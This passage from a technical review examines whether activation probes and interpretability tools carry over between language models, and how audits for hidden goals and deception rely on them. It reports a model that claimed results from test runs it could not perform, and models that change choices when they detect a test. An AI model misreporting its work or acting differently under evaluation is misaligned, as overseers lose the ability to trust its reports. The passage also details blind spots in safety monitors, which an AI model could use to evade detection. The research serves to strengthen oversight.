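Bakker and Louizos ran the broadest of these tests, using anchors instead of fitted maps. For each input, they join the residual-stream activations from all layers into one vector, which has 131,072 entries for Llama-3.1-8B. They then compute the angle between this vector and the corresponding vector for each of 300 or 600 anchors. A linear probe takes these angles as input, so its input size doesn't depend on the model's width or depth, and researchers don't have to choose a layer. Because the method doesn't rescale the layers before joining them, those with the largest activations can dominate the angles.

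The probes had three kinds of task:

- **Trivia.** Just before a model answers a multiple-choice question, the probe predicts which option is correct.
- **Safety.** A model replies to prompts from BeaverTails or Toxic-chat, and a separate classifier, Llama Guard, labels each reply safe or unsafe. The probe predicts the label from the model's activations during the reply.
- **Mathematics.** After the first 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

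The first two tasks used six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model was the target in turn, with the other five as sources, which gives 30 ordered pairs. The mathematics task used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B, because several of the original six models solved too few problems.

When several sources are available, one can choose among them without labels from the target. Bakker and Louizos tested each source's probe on the other source models and picked the one with the highest average score. The table gives AUROC, with two answer options for the trivia tasks:

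| Dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Transferred, average source | Transferred, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 94.8 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| SciQ | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 89.4 | 89.1 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| MATH-500 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 78.0 |

Replacing activations with angles lowered probe performance only slightly within one model and improved it on mathematics. After transfer with a selected source, probes retained on average 91% of their above-chance performance for trivia, 85% for safety, 88% for mathematics, and 99% for the easier task of predicting which option the model itself would choose. The paper's main claim, that transferred probes keep at least 85% of above-chance performance, refers to the lowest of these averages. Individual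 datasets fell below it, with retention of 81% on BeaverTails and 59% on TruthfulQA. With an average source instead of a selected one, retention was about 76% for safety and 79% for mathematics.

The BeaverTails scores are also imprecise. Only 2% to 12% of the six models' replies were unsafe, so a test set of 200 replies contained about 4 to 24 positive examples. The score of 86.4 has a standard error of 4.6 points.

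Transferring a probe may hurt detection more than AUROC suggests when an operator can tolerate only a few false alarms. Bakker and Louizos also measured recall at a 10% false-positive rate, which is the share of positive examples a probe catches when 10% of negative examples trigger false alarms. With a selected source, recall fell from 82.0% to 63.5% on BeaverTails, from 65.9% to 53.0% on Toxic-chat and from 49.1% to 38.7% on MATH-500. On TruthfulQA, the transferred probe's recall was only 34.0%.

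Suppose a target model produces 1,000 replies, 50 of them unsafe. At the BeaverTails rates, the target model's own anchored probe would catch 41 of the unsafe replies and the transferred probe would catch 32, each with 95 false alarms. The operator would also have to find the threshold that gives this false-alarm rate on the target model. AUROC and this recall figure don't show whether the source model's threshold still works, because both come from ranking the target model's own labelled examples.

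The scale of the anchor distances appears to differ between models. When Bakker and Louizos replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, transfer between models averaged an AUROC of only 57.7 on BeaverTails and 62.9 on Toxic-chat. Rescaling the inputs with the target model's anchor activations raised these scores to 76.5 and 78.0. Linear probes ranked examples well without rescaling, but the difference in scale could still affect classification at a fixed threshold.

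**Changes in size and version.** A trivia probe built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 94.8 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 96.0 for the larger model's own probe. A probe transferred from the larger model to the smaller one scored 50.5, compared with 68.2 for the smaller model's own probe.

Anchored probes that combined six layers also degraded less after safety fine-tuning than ordinary single-layer probes did, losing at most about 4 points. Anchoring may not explain all of this improvement, because on Qwen2.5-7B, anchored single-layer probes lost more than ordinary ones did. The improvement on that model therefore depended on combining layers.

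### When the target has the information but the probe fails

Transfer can fail even when the target model has the property. On TruthfulQA, probes from all five other models failed on Llama-3.2-3B, with an average AUROC of 46.4, although a probe trained on that model worked well. Mathematics probes scored 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, which was outside the original pool, while its own probe scored 78.7. The trivia probes transferred well to GPT-OSS-20B, so its representations were not generally incompatible.

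Transfer can also fail in only one direction. On BeaverTails, Llama-3.1-8B's probe had an AUROC of 82.9 on Mistral-7B, but Mistral's probe scored 42.9 on Llama. Mistral's probe also did badly on most of the other models. This suggests a problem with what that probe learned, since the geometric relationship between two models is the same in both directions.

Similarity scores predicted these failures poorly. Across 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, the agreement between two models' anchor distances had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with transfer performance. Linear CKA was not a reliable predictor either. Checking whether a particular probe works after transfer therefore still requires some labelled examples from the target.

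### What a successful transfer leaves open

A transferred probe may detect something that only correlates with the intended property. In the trivia task, the probe should identify the correct option, but a probe that detects which option the model is about to choose would also score well if the model is usually right. The results are consistent with probes detecting the model's choice. Across 36 combinations of target and dataset, the target's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the success of probes transferred to it. Every TruthfulQA probe failed on Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 55.8% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. Scoring the probes only on questions that the target gets wrong would separate the two possibilities.

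The safety task has a similar limitation. Llama Guard assigned the labels from the text of the prompt and reply, so a probe could succeed by detecting what the text says. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that a probe for something absent from the text, such as whether a model believes its own answer, would also transfer. Steering provides stronger evidence than probing because when the 2B model's German vector makes the 9B model reply in German, the direction has a causal effect in the 9B model.

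A fitted map may make two networks appear to share a feature that only one of them represents. Suppose the source has a direction for fraudulent claims, while the target represents only whether a text is about insurance. If most fraudulent claims in the fitting texts concern insurance, the best linear map will predict the source's fraud direction from the target's insurance direction. The transferred probe will then appear to work until someone tests it on honest insurance claims or on fraud in another field. Repeating the procedure with an untrained target would show how much of the probe's performance depends on what the target has learned.

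The anchor method has no fitted map, but its probe can also succeed without a matching feature. In the safety task, the 600 anchors were the prompts used to train the probe. A linear probe on distances to these anchors can work much like a nearest-neighbour rule, flagging a reply because it lies close to prompts that tend to produce unsafe replies. Such a probe can transfer between two models as long as the same examples are close together in both.

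Another experiment by Bakker and Louizos supports this interpretation. They hid which anchor was which and tried to match anchors between two models using only the distances among them. This matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. Despite the wrong matches, transferred safety probes had an average AUROC of 79.0, compared with 83.2 when the true matches were known and 54.8 with random ones. The probes seem to rely on the broad arrangement of the examples, and many anchors can substitute for one another.

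Good transfer on one set of inputs may not extend to another. When Bakker and Louizos changed both the model and the dataset, a probe trained on Toxic-chat had an AUROC of 79.6 on BeaverTails, but one trained on BeaverTails scored only 65.1 on Toxic-chat. Toxic-chat conversations, which come from real users, were farther from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails examples were from the Toxic-chat anchors. Adding unlabelled anchors from both datasets did not consistently solve the problem. An anchor set can poorly describe inputs unlike any of its examples, and a fitted map can be wrong in directions rarely represented in the texts used to fit it. Both methods therefore have the least supporting data for rare and deliberately unusual inputs.

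## Which measurements would support an audit

An audit examines a model's internals for dangerous properties such as hidden goals or deception. Universality matters only when a conclusion about one network depends on something from another, such as a probe, a list of labelled features or a record of past success. What the auditor reuses determines how much the networks must have in common, and so which measurement could justify the reuse.

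### Current practice

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described several audits of this kind. For Claude Mythos Preview, it trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through a post-training snapshot of the model, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*. The SAE's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". To find which features affected the output, Anthropic used gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a feature's activation changed slightly.

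Anthropic also uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In an NLA, one language model turns an activation vector into a short text, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. The NLAs in the paper explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

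During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA texts suggested that the model represented the user as probably not a native English speaker. This led the team to training data that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated responses. But NLA texts also contain made-up details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the text may name a king whom the passage never mentions, although the general theme is usually right.

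Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a more automated procedure. An investigator built on Claude read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged and used an NLA to look for differences between the model's internal state and what it wrote. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one coding session, the model reported the results of test runs although it could not run code. The NLA's texts at that point described an invented experiment. Anthropic found patterns similar to those in earlier models and judged that none indicated significant misalignment.

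All the activations in that analysis came from an early snapshot of the model, so applying its conclusions to the released version assumes that later training did not change the relevant internals much. This assumption is much weaker than universality across separately trained networks, but it still has to hold across two different sets of weights.

Laboratories also compare a model with its predecessors. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports the share of audit transcripts in which internal readings showed the model treating a situation as a test and letting this influence a substantive choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's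 behaviour.

The comparison also requires equally sensitive tools. If the true share were 45% for both models, a tool that detects 80% of cases would give 36% for one, and a tool that detects 95% would give 43% for the other. A laboratory that rebuilds its tools for each model should test them on transcripts with known answers before it interprets a difference of this size.

Probes have a different role because they can run continuously after release. Bakker and Louizos note that developers already use them to detect misuse in products, and cite work on probes for Google's Gemini models.

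Auditors using SAEs and NLAs mostly rebuild these tools for each model. Anthropic trained the Mythos Preview SAE on that model's own activations, and both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The investigation procedure, however, carried over from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1. Audits of this kind need only the method to generalise, so an SAE or NLA trained on each of two models could still work even if the models had no features in common.

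On each new model, auditors can partly check whether a method has generalised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the NLA's readings of evaluation awareness were more common on test transcripts than on real user traffic, and that making the tests more realistic reduced them. They relied on these comparisons because nobody can observe what a model believes, so they could not check the readings against the truth.

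### Five plans that rely on other networks

Other plans would save work by reusing tools or findings. They need claims of very different strength:

| Plan | Claim it needs | Measurement | Controls | Result that would sink it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse a catalogue of labelled features | Matched features, including rare ones; also matched function if the labels describe effects | Match each feature on new text, then test whether its old label predicts when the match fires | Same-network match rate at similar frequency; an untrained network; texts about neighbouring concepts | Labels for neighbouring concepts predict the matches equally well |
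| Reuse a probe on a successor | Shared information about one property, in a form the old probe can read | Recall on labelled cases from the successor, at the false-positive rate used in practice | The successor's own probe; an untrained network; cases that separate the property from its correlates | The successor's own probe works, but the old one misses too many cases |
| Find what fine-tuning added by comparison with the base model | Features that both models have must appear as shared | A crosscoder, then interventions on the features that appear new | A copy fine-tuned on harmless data; a copy with a known addition | The harmless copy yields as many suspicious features, or the known addition goes unnoticed |
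| Validate a method on small models with planted flaws | The method works across model sizes and origins of the flaw; features need not match | Detection rate in blind tests, by model size and by how the flaw arose | Models without flaws; kinds of flaw that the method's designers have not seen | Detection falls as models grow, or depends on how the flaw was planted |
| Infer from a missing feature that a property is absent | Every network with the property has a feature for it that the tool can find | Detection rate after planting the property in copies of the audited model | Several SAE seeds, layers and dictionary sizes; realistic rarity | The tool often misses the planted property |

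A similarity score for a whole layer is not one of these measurements, because it averages over everything the layer represents, while an audit usually concerns a few features that rarely fire.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 directions with variance 1, plus a feature for deception that fires on one input in 10,000, at ten times the standard deviation of a typical direction. The feature's variance is about 100/10,000, or 0.01. Since CKA weights directions by squared variance, deleting the feature would lower the score by about 0.01²/1,000, or one ten-millionth. There is also a 90% chance that the feature never fires in a sample of 1,024 inputs, in which case no measure computed from those activations could detect its loss.

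Choosing inputs with many examples of deception keeps deception from being rare in the data, but a whole-layer score still averages over everything the two networks represent about those inputs. The score could be high because the networks represent topic, language and style similarly, even if they represent deception differently. Whole-layer scores are useful for deciding which layers to connect, but they poorly predicted whether transferred probes would work, so a high score doesn't replace testing the probe.

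### Testing the property itself

An auditor can most directly check whether a probe still works on a successor model by testing it on labelled cases where that model does and doesn't show the property. For a deception probe, these would be deceptive and honest replies that the successor itself produced. Running the probe while the model reads a text about deception is a weaker test, since the probe could pass by recognising the topic.

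How much of this testing a new version needs depends on what changed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes for several safety-related properties on updated versions of open-weight models. Most probes kept their performance after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Probes for private personal information degraded most, while probes for whether a model refuses or complies with a request were comparatively stable.

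Duan concludes that training a model to change a behaviour doesn't necessarily disable the probe for that behaviour. An auditor therefore can't identify which probes to check just by listing the behaviours that fine-tuning targeted. These updates all started from the weights on which the probes were trained, but a successor trained from scratch has new coordinates, so the probe would also depend on a map or a set of anchors.

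A catalogue of labelled features needs many such tests, because each label is a separate claim. In one small experiment, a linear map was used to transfer 45 SAE decoder directions from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-3-27B, and an NLA trained on Gemma described the mapped directions. On average, its descriptions were closer to the original feature's description than to those of the other features. But it described a feature labelled "food and recipes" as one for preparing mushrooms, and someone who knew only the new description would have had no reason to doubt it.

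An audit's outcome could depend on whether a feature represents "deception" or "fiction about deception", though such distinctions may not matter for broad topics. The feature's label needs testing on texts where only one of the two descriptions applies, and the pass mark should account for how often a second SAE trained on the same network recovers the feature.

A catalogue of an older model's features also has no entries for features that only a newer model learned, even if every old entry still applies. Anthropic describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and some of the newer model's abilities may depend on features that Opus 4.6 lacks. Matching features between the two models can save labelling work, but the auditor still has to examine the newer model's unmatched features.

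### When one conversation in 10,000 is harmful

A loss of recall is easy to overlook when harms are rare. For example, a hypothetical service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of which are harmful. The operator sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless conversations trigger an alarm.

At that threshold, a probe trained on the deployed model catches 80% of the harmful conversations, while a probe transferred from its predecessor catches 50%:

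| | Model's own probe | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 80 | 50 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The transferred probe misses two and a half times as many harmful conversations, but the daily number of alarms falls only from 10,079 to 10,049. Chance alone would change that number by about 100, so the operator could not detect the failure from the number of alarms.

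AUROC would not make the problem obvious either. If each probe's scores for harmful and harmless conversations follow bell curves of equal width, these recall figures correspond to an AUROC of 98.7 for the model's own probe and 95.0 for the transferred one. The transferred probe therefore retains 92% of the above-chance performance, by the retention formula used for transferred probes. The operator would have to accept a false-positive rate of 6.9%, or about 69,000 false alarms a day, to restore the transferred probe's recall to 80%.

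The same two curves show how the gap depends on the threshold:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Caught by own probe | Caught by transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 97 | 85 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 53 | 22 |

Published tests often report recall at a 10% false-positive rate. With harm this rare, that would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day. An operator who can review only 1,000 a day needs a much stricter threshold, where the transferred probe does relatively worse. An auditor should therefore measure recall at the threshold the operator will use.

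Setting the threshold is fairly easy. Because almost all traffic is harmless, the operator can take a large sample of unlabelled conversations from the new model and choose the score that 1% of them exceed. Measuring recall is harder because it requires harmful cases. A random sample of 10,000 conversations contains one harmful case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

This shortage occurs in real tests even when harm is much more common. When Bakker and Louizos tested transferred safety probes on OLMo-3-7B, about 1% of the model's replies to BeaverTails prompts were unsafe. One of the three test sets contained no unsafe replies, so its AUROC was undefined. For their original six models, the recall of 63.5% on BeaverTails had a standard error of 10.5 percentage points.

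Auditors can collect more harmful cases by writing prompts that provoke them, but a probe's recall on these cases may differ from its recall on harm that arises in ordinary use. In the example, the operator could send the roughly 10,000 daily alarms to a slower, more accurate classifier. This would remove most of the false alarms but would not recover the 50 harmful conversations that the transferred probe missed.

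### What fine-tuning added

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model depends less on universality than comparing other networks does, because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights. The main risk is that a feature both models share looks new in the fine-tuned model. A crosscoder's sparsity penalty can cause this error, and checking the base model's activations can reveal it.

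Even a truly new feature is not necessarily dangerous, because any fine-tuning is likely to change something. The auditor therefore needs to compare the audited model with a copy of the base model given a similar amount of fine-tuning on harmless data. If the harmless copy has 40 new features that mention secrecy and the audited model has 42, the count alone is very weak evidence of danger. The evidence is much stronger if only the audited model has a feature that makes it conceal its actions, and removing that feature stops the concealment.

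Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model cannot reveal dangerous properties that the base model already had. Fine-tuning could also make an old feature fire in new situations without changing its direction, which a search for new directions would miss. The auditor should therefore also compare how often shared features fire in the two models, and on which inputs.

This plan does not extend easily to two models trained from scratch. They differ in everything that varies with the seed, the training data and the architecture, so the few differences that matter for safety would be much harder to pick out.

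### Trusting tests on planted flaws

Researchers can test an audit method on a model with a planted flaw because they know what the audit should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had auditing agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned in an earlier study. Agents with access to an NLA found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. They could find it without seeing the training data that had caused the misalignment, and the NLA had not been trained on that data either.

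This is good evidence that the method can work, but success on a few planted flaws leaves much uncertainty about how often it would work on other models. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature with a causal effect in all ten fine-tuned models tested. If those ten were a random sample of the models of interest, the true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at a 95% confidence level. Showing a success rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level would take 59 successes without a failure.

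However, planted flaws are not a random sample of possible flaws. Researchers usually install them through brief fine-tuning on data chosen for the purpose, which may concentrate their effects in a few directions. A goal that developed gradually over a long training run could be spread across many features and layers. Model size could also matter, because the share of neurons that match across seeds falls as language models grow. A method that relies on single neurons might therefore work on small models but fail on large ones. This matters less for a method that retrains its tools for each model.

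A convincing test would vary the size of the model and how it acquired the flaw. Some models should have no flaw, since a method that flags every model as suspicious would otherwise score perfectly, and the auditors should not know which models those are. Extending the result to a somewhat larger model would be reasonable if detection stayed high from one billion to 100 billion parameters and for flaws installed in several ways, but not if detection had succeeded at only one size.

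Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on experience with other models to argue that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It cites earlier Anthropic models and the company's experience with adversarially designed training processes, though it draws a weaker conclusion from the adversarial training. It also relies on an alignment assessment of the models themselves. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale. Such a change would weaken any inference from smaller or older models.

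### Why absence is the hardest to support

If an SAE on one model has a feature for deceiving the user and an SAE on a second model has no match for it, the second model may not deceive users. It may also represent deception in a different layer, or the inputs may never have prompted it to deceive anyone. Another possibility is that its SAE failed to isolate the feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that SAE features can have "unpredictable coverage gaps".

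How much a failed search should reassure an auditor depends on how often the search succeeds when the property is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the auditor initially gives a 10% chance that the model has a hidden goal, and that the tool never reports one that isn't there. If the tool finds nothing, the remaining probability is

0.10 × (1 − s) / [0.10 × (1 − s) + 0.90],

where s is the share of real hidden goals that the tool detects:

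| Detection rate s | Chance of a hidden goal after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The same-network match rate does not measure s, because two SAEs could both miss the same feature. If the match rate is low, such as 42%, a missing match proves little, even when the auditor trains several SAEs.

A better way to estimate s is to plant the property in copies of the audited model, train new SAEs on the copies and measure how often those SAEs reveal it. This avoids assuming that two separately trained networks represent the property alike, but it still assumes that a planted goal resembles one that arose naturally. The planted behaviour also has to be as rare in the SAEs' training text as the natural behaviour would be, or the test will be too easy.

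Other tools can also miss a property. An NLA that explains 80% of a layer's variance leaves 20% out of its descriptions, and a rare property could easily be in that 20%. It also reads only one layer. A probe trained on labelled cases can test for a property more directly, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal usually has no confirmed examples of it in the model, and there may be none to find because the model may not have the goal.

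An auditor who searches for a property and doesn't find it can report that result with an estimate of how likely the search was to find the property if it were present. The auditor can conclude that the property is absent only if that likelihood is high. Overall similarity to a model known to be safe can't replace this estimate, because two models can be almost identical on ordinary text and differ in one hidden goal.

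### The case for reuse as the default

There is still a reasonable case for reusing tools until someone shows that they fail. Capable models tend to agree on which inputs are close together, at least in broad categories, and anchored probes usually kept most of their above-chance performance on another language model. If most probes still work on a new model, discarding all of them wastes useful information. Bakker and Louizos argue that transfer also spreads the work of developing a probe over several models, and lets people build probes for models or data they can't access.

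Rebuilding a probe also has risks, because the new probe needs labelled examples from the new model, and there may be only a handful when the property is rare. An old probe trained on thousands of examples could then do better than a new one trained on twenty. The old probe is also available on the day the new model is released, when there may be no other probe.

Moving a probe to a different model can reduce its performance less than moving it to different data. In tests by Bakker and Louizos on Toxic-chat, using an anchored probe from another model lowered AUROC by about 6 points on average, while keeping the model but training the probe on BeaverTails lowered it by about 17. On BeaverTails the order was reversed, with a loss of about 14 points for another model's probe and about 9 for a probe trained on Toxic-chat. Operators who trust a probe on new kinds of conversation, often without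 much thought, are already taking a risk of similar size.

This argument relies on averages, but an operator deploys one probe on one model. On Toxic-chat, transferred probes reached 87.6 on OLMo-3-7B, close to the 89.6 of the model's own probe. On Gemma-3-12B they reached only 72.6, compared with 86.9 for the model's own probe, and results varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 11.4 points. Both models came from families outside the original pool, and an operator could not have predicted from the shared geometry which one would have the poor transfer.

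Whether reuse is a sensible default therefore depends on what happens when the tool is wrong. In screening, people or a better classifier check the alarms, so a reused probe that raises too many wastes time but does little other harm. But a lack of alarms looks the same whether the traffic is harmless or the probe has stopped working. An operator could reasonably run the old probe from the first day while collecting labelled cases from the new model. Duan found that information available before deployment can predict which probes are most likely to degrade, so the operator can check those first. Duan also recommends realigning probes without labels as the default repair after fine-tuning, although only labelled cases can show whether the repair restored recall.
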